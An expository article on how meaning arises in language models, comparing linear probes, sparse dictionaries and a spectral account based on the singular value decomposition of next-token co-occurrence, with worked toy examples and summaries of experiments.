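# Linear probes, sparse dictionaries and spectral analysis as explanations of how meaning emerges in language models

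## What has to be explained, and the terms the debate uses

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a single task, next-token prediction, in which it must assign a high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next in a passage. The task includes no labels for nouns, animals or tense, yet in a trained model the vectors that represent words for animals lie apart from those for plants, plurals apart from singulars, and past forms apart from present ones. Three lines of research try to explain this. Probing trains simple classifiers to detect such distinctions from the vectors. Sparse-dictionary learning breaks each vector into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Spectral analysis derives the arrangement of the vectors from patterns in the training text, using the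 singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra.

A toy experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, illustrates the puzzle. They trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as "hunts in groups" and subjects such as "dog" or "tulip". The training data didn't label anything as an animal or a plant. After training, the subjects and the attribute phrases had both separated into an animal cluster and a plant cluster. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use "semantic" broadly, to cover tense and parts of speech as well as meaning in the narrow sense. A concept, in the same broad sense, is a distinction a person could state, such as animal versus plant or singular versus plural.

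### One sentence through a model

If the training text contains "Long live the king", the model is trained to predict "live" from "Long", "the" from "Long live", and "king" from "Long live the". The text before the token being predicted is called the context. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every position in the context. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer adds its result to the hidden state it received, so information from early layers remains available to later layers, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes.

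After the last layer comes the readout, a matrix with one row per token. The inner product of the last hidden state h with a token's row w gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(king | x) = exp(h · w(king)) / Σ exp(h · w(y))

Here x is the context and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The training loss for this exercise is −log p(king | x). Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower this loss, then moves on to more text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

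The same context can recur with other endings, such as "queen" or "republic". Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore restate the task as fitting a distribution over next tokens for each distinct context. Most entries in each distribution are zero, because few tokens can follow any given context. Their spectral account starts from the table of which tokens ever follow which contexts.

### Concepts as directions

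The readout already suggests how a direction could carry a concept. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", and the long sum cancels:

log p(queen | x) − log p(king | x) = h · (w(queen) − w(king))

The odds between the two words depend only on how far the hidden state lies along one direction, the difference between their rows in the readout. If the difference between the rows for "woman" and "man" points the same way, that direction also sets the odds between those words, and it is reasonable to call it a direction for male versus female.

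The linear representation hypothesis is the more general idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers use the name for several different claims. Some mean that the differences between paired words all lie along a common line. Others mean that a linear classifier can predict the concept from the hidden state, or that adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles) unifies these claims.

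They then tested 27 concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2, including noun number, verb forms and pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words and checked whether the difference for a pair left out of the average pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs of words did. They also gave the model the context "Long live the", for which its most likely next word was "king", and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female direction to the last hidden state. "Queen" became the most likely next word, and at the largest amount "king" was no longer among the top five.

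Some concepts, such as "is an animal", have no obvious opposite, unlike male and female. In a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the definition to such concepts and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them.

The training objective alone cannot determine whether two concept directions are perpendicular. Applying an invertible matrix to all the rows of the readout, and the compensating transformation to the hidden states, changes the angles between directions but leaves every probability the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

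*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason to expect networks to represent properties as directions. Linear operations make up most of a network's computation, so a neuron can pick up a linearly stored property in one step, whereas a property stored in some other way would need further layers to unpack. The property may still be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from properties to vector is linear.

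This is a plausibility argument, and the proofs by Park and colleagues cover only the last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem. It also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every property a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because finding a property that is not a direction does not contradict it.

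Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and data each time. One of their examples shows how much the choice of concept matters. Linear classifiers on a model trained on the board game Othello distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers.

### Superposition

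A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In this usage, a feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active.

When feature directions overlap, a measurement of one feature picks up part of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates this error for five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, measuring one of them by projection gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour adds the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. A network can still work despite such errors if few features are active at once. It also has more room than a plane provides, since the number of directions that can be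 perpendicular to one another within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

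*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the superposition hypothesis to include features that occupy several dimensions rather than a single line, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

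If superposition holds, a model represents more features than its representation space has dimensions, which affects the choice of method. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so there are too few of them to give each feature its own axis. A sparse dictionary can have more entries than the space has dimensions. A probe looks for one concept at a time, so it doesn't need a complete list of features.

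### What, when and why

The question of how meaning emerges combines three others. What does the model represent, and in what form? When in training does each concept appear? Why does next-token prediction produce concepts at all?

Probing and sparse-dictionary learning are both used to find out what a model represents, but only probing requires the researcher to choose a concept in advance. The researcher labels examples of the concept and tests whether a linear classifier, the probe, can predict the labels from the model's hidden states. If it can, the concept is decodable. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for learning a dictionary, needs no labels. It learns to reconstruct each hidden state from a few active features, and the researcher then inspects the features to see which inputs activate them.

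Neither result shows that the model uses what the researcher found. Lee and colleagues stress this distinction between forming a representation and using it. A concept may be decodable from a hidden state even though the later layers don't use it. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as the one that turned "king" into "queen".

Researchers need checkpoints saved during training to find out when a concept appears using probes or dictionaries. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys work that ran probes on a series of checkpoints and found that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pre-training. Researchers can also follow a feature through training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once. The spectral account predicts from the text itself that broad distinctions appear before fine ones.

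Zhao and Thrampoulidis built their spectral account to explain how semantics arises from the optimisation, and they do not claim to offer the best method for extracting it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give another explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that hidden yes-or-no concepts lie behind both contexts and next tokens. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and the next token settles it. They find a two-way classification problem inside the prediction task. With the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent on a simplified form of that problem converges to the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin, and this direction is the same for every pair of tokens that differ only in the concept. The result explains why concepts should be linear but not where they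 come from, since their existence is an assumption of the model.

Lee and colleagues also report evidence that the training text may affect which relations take a linear form. In the models tested, the relation between a country and its capital is linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, and countries co-occur with their capitals more often than companies do with their chief executives. They caution that this may be only a correlation.

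### Word vectors before transformers

In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth proposed that a word's meaning depends on the words it appears with. Around 1990, latent semantic analysis turned this idea into linear algebra by counting which words occur in which documents and applying the singular value decomposition to the resulting table. Spectral analysis descends directly from this method. In 2013 word2vec began to learn word vectors by prediction instead of counting, but a year later Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that it implicitly factorises a table of word co-occurrences.

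Word2vec also popularized the idea that directions in a vector space can represent meaning, which linear probes rely on. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". This arithmetic was not always reliable. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

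Researchers began applying sparse dictionaries to word vectors in the 2010s. Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell published sparse, non-negative word vectors in 2012, aiming to make each dimension interpretable. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted existing vectors into longer ones, for instance from 300 entries to 3,000, with more than 90% of the entries set to zero. To test whether the new dimensions made sense, they showed judges four words that ranked high on a dimension and one intruder that did not. The judges identified the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Faruqui and colleagues also trained logistic classifiers on the vectors, much as researchers train probes on hidden states, and the sparse vectors did better than the originals on every text-classification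 task.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, came closest to joining the strands, offering both an explanation of how word vectors combine several senses and a way to separate them. They studied vectors that stay the same in every context. Starting from a statistical model of how topics generate words, they derived that an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights given by how often each sense occurs. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into made-up ones and retraining. With ten such pairs, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. They then fitted a dictionary of about 2,000 directions to 300-dimensional vectors, allowing each word at most five. The dictionary separated "tie" into clothing, sports results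 and electrical wiring, among other senses, though the last direction or two for a word was often a mistake.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge this ancestry and trace today's sparse autoencoders back to it. They distinguish their own account from probing and dictionary learning, which analyse a model after training, because they want to derive the structure from the training itself. They leave the connections between the approaches to future work.

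## The spectral view, in which meaning comes from patterns of co-occurrence

In latent semantic analysis, the researcher chooses what to count and how to factorise the resulting table. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that next-token prediction determines both choices. If they are right, a researcher could work out from the text and the training objective alone which distinctions the vectors will carry. The argument does not rely on attention or any other part of the transformer, so it should hold for any network that trains well enough on the task.

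In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out which table the vectors come to factorise. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built on this result by asking what the factors mean.

### From a text to singular dimensions

The support matrix S has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every distinct context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the token follows the context at least once and 0 otherwise, so S does not record how often the token follows the context.

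Centring subtracts each column's mean from the column. If k of the V tokens can follow a context, the ones in that context's column become 1 − k/V and the zeros become −k/V. A context that any token could follow would become a column of zeros, which is reasonable because it doesn't distinguish between tokens.

A made-up example with four words and four contexts is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that "The organism that can move is" leads to "dog" or "trout", and "The organism that grows roots is" to "tulip" or "oak". "Stays warm-blooded" leads only to "dog", and "lives in water" only to "trout". The centred support matrix is then:

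| | can move | grows roots | stays warm-blooded | lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| trout | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| tulip | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| oak | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of a score for every word, a score for every context and one overall weight, the singular value. To find what a pattern contributes to a cell, multiply the word's score, the context's score and the weight. The first pattern is the one that comes closest to the whole table by itself, the second comes closest to what is left over, and so on. In symbols:

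S̃ = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here S̃ is the centred support matrix, uₖ holds the word scores of pattern k, vₖ holds its context scores, and σₖ is its singular value. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors. Each pattern, together with its scores and singular value, is called a singular dimension.

In the example, the first singular dimension has a weight of about 1.58 and separates the animals, "dog" and "trout" (both 0.5), from the plants, "tulip" and "oak" (both −0.5). The second has a weight of 1 and separates "dog" (0.71) from "trout" (−0.71), with both plants at zero. There is no third dimension because no context in the data distinguishes "tulip" from "oak".

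Zhao and Thrampoulidis did this calculation on their organism data and obtained six singular dimensions. The first separated animals from plants among both subjects and attributes. The second separated mammals from other animals among the subjects. Among the attributes, it contrasted warm blood with living in water, but it also contrasted growing roots with reproducing by pollen, which has nothing to do with mammals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call every singular dimension a concept, whether or not it matches a distinction a person could state.

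### Why training would arrive at the same factors

A language model never constructs this table, but it is connected to it through the scores it gives to tokens. Let W be the readout, with one word vector per row, and let H hold the last hidden state for each context, with one context vector per column. The product WH then contains the score of every token in every context, so training a model amounts to factorising a table of scores. Zhao and colleagues had to establish which table is being factorised.

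Suppose that in some text "Long live the" precedes "king" 80% of the time, "queen" 20% of the time, and "banana" never. To match the first two frequencies, a model must score "king" higher than "queen" by log 4, or about 1.39. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no finite score for "banana" can match its frequency of zero. Training can always reduce the loss a little more by lowering that score.

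Zhao and colleagues proved that the scores therefore split into two perpendicular parts:

WH ≈ L(in) + r · L(mm)

The first part stays finite and reproduces the frequencies of the tokens that do occur. The second separates the tokens that can follow a context from those that cannot, and depends only on the support matrix. Its multiplier r grows without limit, so the second part eventually dominates. The word and context vectors also grow without limit in length, but their directions converge. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of L(mm), then W approaches UΣ^½Q in direction and H approaches QᵀΣ^½Vᵀ, where Q is an arbitrary rotation.

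The vectors for two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore point in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those tokens differ. The finite part of the scores still lets the model predict those frequencies correctly.

Computing L(mm) exactly requires an optimisation that is feasible only for small datasets, so Zhao and colleagues use the centred support matrix instead. The two have been proved to match in symmetric cases, and elsewhere the evidence is experimental. In the four-word example, the centred support matrix puts "dog" at (0.63, 0.71), "trout" at (0.63, −0.71) and both plants at (−0.63, 0). The context "stays warm-blooded" is at (0.40, 0.71), close to the direction of "dog".

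The proof rests on strong assumptions. It lets training move each context vector anywhere, regardless of which words the context contains. A real network computes the vector from those words, so contexts with similar wording tend to get similar vectors even when different words follow them. The proof also requires the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and training to run long enough for the loss to approach the lowest value that the data allow. It represents endless gradient descent by adding a penalty on large weights and shrinking that penalty to zero.

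The columns of the table are informative only if contexts recur with different continuations. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) acknowledge in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts almost never do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that the beginnings of a passage are also contexts with their own columns, and that short beginnings do recur.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer and text simplified from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The text had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, and the vectors had 128 dimensions. They trained the transformer until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum, and found that the angles between its vectors were very similar to the angles calculated from the text alone. In a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, contexts with identical sets of next tokens had closely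 aligned vectors, while the vectors of contexts with no next token in common had low correlations.

The smaller experiment satisfied the assumptions by design, apart from the free context vectors. It is good evidence that a transformer can behave like the simplified model, but most language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that such a model keeps the singular dimensions with the largest singular values and loses the rest. They tested this conjecture with three-dimensional vectors, synthetic data and a simplified loss, and the three singular values the model learned converged to the three largest in the data.

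### Why broad distinctions would come first

The result about learning order comes from research on human cognition. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps to study how knowledge of categories develops. They applied the singular value decomposition to the correlations between the network's inputs and its target outputs. The dimension that separated animals from plants had a larger singular value than the finer dimensions for birds versus fish and flowers versus trees, because it accounted for more of the training data. The network learned dimensions with larger singular values sooner.

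Zhao and Thrampoulidis noticed that their model with free context vectors is a network of this kind. The input is the identity of a context, the first layer looks up its vector in H, and the second layer multiplies that vector by W. To apply the earlier mathematics, they replaced the cross-entropy loss of real language models with square loss, so training minimises the sum of the squared differences between WH and the centred support matrix.

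Let s be the strength with which WH currently expresses a singular dimension whose singular value is σ. If the vectors start out small and aligned with the singular vectors, then in suitable units of time:

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

The right side has a factor of s because W and H learn through each other, so a dimension that is nearly absent from one gets almost no signal to grow in the other. The strength starts at a small value, e^(−2δ), and at first grows roughly as e^(−2δ + 2σt). It remains negligible until about t = δ/σ, then rises quickly and levels off at σ. As the starting value shrinks towards zero, the rise becomes a sudden step. The model therefore learns singular dimension k at a time proportional to 1/σₖ. In the four-word example, it would learn to separate animals from plants at about 0.63δ and "dog" from "trout" at δ.

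The ordering depends on having two layers. With a single layer, the factor of s disappears, and Saxe and colleagues showed that the network then learns essentially all the dimensions at the same time.

The proof assumes square loss and vectors that start aligned with the singular vectors. In experiments, small random starting values gave qualitatively similar curves. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no proof for cross-entropy, because the singular dimensions affect one another during training. In their cross-entropy runs, the dimensions that ended up largest began to grow first, and they kept growing instead of levelling off.

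Real training also differs from the setting of the proof. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores is the model's probabilities minus the observed frequencies, so near the start of training the model responds to how often tokens follow each context. The support matrix, which ignores those frequencies, becomes the main influence only late in training. The order in which a real model learns its first distinctions may therefore depend on a table of frequencies rather than on the support matrix. This would make little difference where the same broad distinctions dominate both tables.

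Zhao and Thrampoulidis also tracked a two-layer transformer as it learned the organism data. After 20 epochs (passes through the data), it had learned the broad classes, animals and plants. Finer ones, such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen", appeared between epochs 40 and 200.

A second experiment shows that a large singular value doesn't have to correspond to a broad category. It used an image classifier trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Each image counts as a context with one correct label. For this imbalance, the theory gives three singular values in a ratio of about 3.2 to 2.3 to 1. The largest corresponds to the difference between the two common classes, the next to the difference between common and rare classes, and the smallest to the difference between the two rare classes. The classifier learned these differences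 in that order. By step 13 it recognised the common classes, at step 55 it was still confusing the rare ones with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

None of these digits is a broader category than another. The singular value measures how much of the table a distinction accounts for, which can be a lot because the distinction is broad or because it has many examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis showed that reducing the weight of the common classes in the loss makes all the singular values equal, and the model then learns every distinction at the same time. *The implicit geometry of language* (Zhao, 2025) presents this as a way to speed up the learning of underrepresented features.

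### Groups of words from combinations of signs

For ordinary text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the table from TinyStories and from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They reduced each dataset to 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens. On most individual singular dimensions, the highest-scoring words did not form a category that a person would recognise.

Combinations of dimensions worked better than single ones. Words are grouped together if their scores on the first p singular dimensions have the same pattern of positive and negative signs. Each group occupies one orthant, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant. Each dimension divides the words into two sides, but which side is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the word and context scores on that dimension leaves the table unchanged.

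Some words belong to a group more clearly than others. The typicality of a word z in its group is the sum of the sizes of its scores on the chosen dimensions:

typicality(z) = |u₁(z)| + |u₂(z)| + … + |uₚ(z)|

In the four-word example, "dog" has the pattern (+, +) and a typicality of 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21. A word whose scores are all near zero also falls into some orthant, but its typicality is low, so it is a weak member of it. The same definitions apply to contexts.

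With five to seven dimensions, the TinyStories data produced groups for past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. WikiText produced groups for months, numbers, units of measurement, and prepositions and conjunctions together. Using more dimensions produces narrower groups. In TinyStories, one combination of signs on the first two dimensions identified verbs. The third dimension separated past from present, and the fifth separated forms ending in "-ing" from other present-tense verbs.

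Words also fit the contexts that had the same signs. Contexts ending in "want to" or "have to" shared a sign pattern with infinitives, and contexts ending in "was so" or "was very" shared one with adjectives. This is consistent with the claim that a context gets part of its meaning from what can come next.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged each group by its 40 most typical words. They chose the values of p that gave the most readable groups for the fuller sets of examples in their appendix. Seven dimensions allow 128 sign patterns, and only some of the groups were coherent. They regard this selectivity as a strength, since language doesn't have a category for every mathematical combination. But it also leaves a lot of room for choosing good examples afterwards, and a comparison with randomly chosen directions would have made the case stronger. The groups don't depend entirely on the rule about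 signs, because k-means, a standard clustering method, found several of the same ones when they applied it to the leading singular dimensions. These included past-tense verbs and proper names in TinyStories and numbers in WikiText.

Most of these categories are grammatical. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to the short contexts and small samples, so they looked for richer categories in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They took 50,000 passages of 11 tokens from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training corpus, and cut them into 500,000 contexts. The table for this much text would have taken too much computation to build and factorise, so they used the singular vectors of GPT-2's readout instead. Sign patterns over four to six of these vectors again produced interpretable groups.

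The GPT-2 result shows that sign patterns can reveal categories in the word vectors of a real model. But because the calculation started from the model, it doesn't test whether those categories come from the support matrix, so the result supports the theory less than it may appear to. In this experiment, spectral analysis is used to examine a trained model, much like probing or a sparse dictionary.

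### An exact solution for word2vec-like models

The proofs about next-token prediction require as many dimensions as tokens. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement for a simpler kind of model. Word2vec learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. Levy and Goldberg linked it to a table of the pointwise mutual information of each pair of words, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. In practice, word2vec always has too few dimensions to factorise this table exactly, and before this paper nobody had established which approximation it learns.

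Karkada and colleagues replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, used the same vectors for a word and for its neighbours, and chose weights that reduce the influence of very frequent words. Under these conditions the model factorises a different table:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each entry measures how much more or less often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance, M is 0.67, close to the pointwise mutual information of 0.69. For a pair that never occurs together, M is −2 but the pointwise mutual information is minus infinity. Extreme values like these distort a least-squares approximation, because much of its capacity goes to fitting pairs that hardly ever occur.

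A model with d dimensions learns the d strongest eigenvectors of M, which take the place of singular vectors because M is symmetric. It learns them one at a time, with the same kind of S-shaped growth that Saxe and colleagues found. Karkada and colleagues also derived that small random starting values lead to the same result as aligned ones, although they say the derivation is not yet fully rigorous. The ordering is therefore better supported for these models than for next-token prediction.

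They tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies. Factorising M, with no training, solved 66.3%. Factorising the pointwise mutual information matrix solved 8.4%, or 50.6% with the negative entries set to zero.

Unlike in the TinyStories results, the first few dimensions could be interpreted on their own. The words closest to the first were personal names such as "jones" and "david", which suggests biographies. The second concerned government, the third geography, and one around the tenth war. The hundredth had no apparent theme, and its closest words included "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon". The difference may come from the kind of co-occurrence measured, since words that appear near each other in an encyclopedia tend to share a topic, while words that can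 follow the same short context tend to share a part of speech.

More abstract distinctions also had no dimension of their own. Karkada and colleagues took the differences between paired words, such as "went" and "going", and found that for each type of pair, these differences combined a handful of the strongest eigenvectors with a large amount of what looked like random noise. As a model learned more dimensions, the direction shared by pairs of the same type first stood out more from the noise, then less. This later decline did not always make the model worse at analogies, because the extra dimensions also moved competing words further apart.

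### Months, years and places

Language models also represent concepts that have more than two values. They arrange months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and linear probes can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace all of these patterns to one regularity in text. For example, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, so January and March are related in roughly the same way as June and August.

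In a table of the 12 months with this property, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. If nearby months co-occur most, the slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue. It comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, with equal eigenvalues. Let x be the position of a month in the year, running from −1 to 1. Up to a constant, the month's vector is then:

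(a₁cos πx, a₁sin πx, a₂cos 2πx, a₂sin 2πx, …)

The first two entries trace a circle, and the later entries, which are faster waves with smaller amplitudes, add ripples to it. For years, which do not wrap around, similar mathematics gives an open curve. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model.

These equal eigenvalues are a problem for sign patterns, because the decomposition does not determine the axes of two dimensions that have exactly the same weight. Any rotation of the axes within their plane is equally valid, and rotating them changes which months have which signs. Dividing the months into four quadrants would therefore be arbitrary, although the circle they form is a fact about the text.

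The waves also explain why linear probes can recover dates and coordinates. A straight line can be approximated by a sum of waves, so a weighted sum of the entries in a year's vector can approximate the year itself. Karkada and colleagues proved a bound on the error. For a concept with D dimensions (one for time, two for a map), the squared error from a probe that uses the r strongest components shrinks roughly in proportion to r^(−1/D). The errors they measured for calendar years, using Wikipedia text, followed the prediction. A probe for dates can therefore succeed even if the model has no special mechanism for dates, since simple statistics of the text would be enough.

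Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrences among 25,000 words in Wikipedia, removed every co-occurrence of one month with another, and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (The experiment left out "May", which is also a verb.) The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

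They supported this with a model in which the time of year influences many words. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block has only 144 entries regardless of vocabulary size. So with enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors. Such a concept is a property of the whole vocabulary, and the words that name it contribute only a small part of the evidence.

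The proofs in both papers concern models that give each word the same vector in every sentence. A large language model revises its vectors from layer to layer. When Karkada and colleagues gave a large language model a prompt that made clear that "May" meant the month, its representations of the months became more circular as they passed through the layers. The theory explains why the months form a circle, but not how the circle develops across layers. Karkada and colleagues also regard the geometry that Park et al. found for hierarchies of categories as still unexplained.

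## The probing view, in which meaning is what a simple classifier can read

Unlike spectral analysis, probing requires no theory of training, so researchers can probe any layer of any model whose hidden states they can record, including the middle layers that the spectral proofs do not cover.

### How a linear probe works

To find out whether a model represents the number of a noun, a researcher collects sentences and labels each noun as singular or plural. The researcher then runs the sentences through the model and records the hidden state for each noun at one layer. The model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. Only the probe learns. It takes a hidden state h and computes a probability by logistic regression:

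p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the correct labels have a high probability. In a made-up two-dimensional example, w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The hidden state (1.5, 0.5) gives w · h + b = 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the probe labels it plural. The hidden state (0.2, 0.9) gives −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe labels it singular. The boundary between the two labels is the line where w · h + b = 0.

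For concepts with more than two values, such as parts of speech, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row per label. The model's own readout uses almost the same formula, with tokens in place of labels. Researchers normally train a separate probe for each concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes separate probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence, which all reached high accuracy.

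The researcher scores the probe on examples held out of its training and compares the result with always guessing the most common label. Holding out examples prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising individual sentences, but the same words can still appear in both the training and held-out examples. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested probes on number comparisons in which the held-out pairs were new but the individual numbers were not. Probes on an untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89, where guessing would give about 0.5, probably because the probes had learned a value for each number.

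The best argument for probing is that the researcher chooses the concept and labels the data in advance, which fixes what counts as success. Zhao and Thrampoulidis, by contrast, could choose the number of singular dimensions that gave the most readable groups of words. Probes also take little compute, since they need only recorded hidden states and a standard statistical routine, and researchers can reuse the same labelled data for many models.

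Failed probes are also informative. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked an association set up within the prompt through the training of Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with their training checkpoints. The association became easier to decode during training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probes did no better than guessing by the end of training. A failed probe rules out only a linearly decodable form of the concept as the researcher labelled it. For example, the probes on the Othello model did poorly at distinguishing black from white stones because the model represented the board as "mine" and "yours".

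### Why the classifier is simple

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself does. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a hidden state preserves all of its input, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from it. Such a classifier's success would be no evidence of how the model organises information. A linear probe can learn far fewer functions, so its success depends more on how the hidden states are arranged.

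*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) shows language models putting information from their input into a form that a linear probe can use. Linear probes on eight pretrained models decoded one property of geometric constraints with F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.72, where chance was 0.125. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.) A linear classifier given the problem's raw numbers scored only 0.37. A nonlinear classifier scored about 0.70 from the same numbers without a language model, so the information was already in the input.

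A linear probe can miss a concept that a model stores in a nonlinear form, so some researchers have preferred probes with hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang measured the effect of this extra flexibility.

### Checks on what the probe learns by itself

In Hewitt and Liang's real task, a probe labelled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

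A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real tags but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Narrowing the layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the real tags. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags, so using a simple probe is not enough to prevent memorisation.

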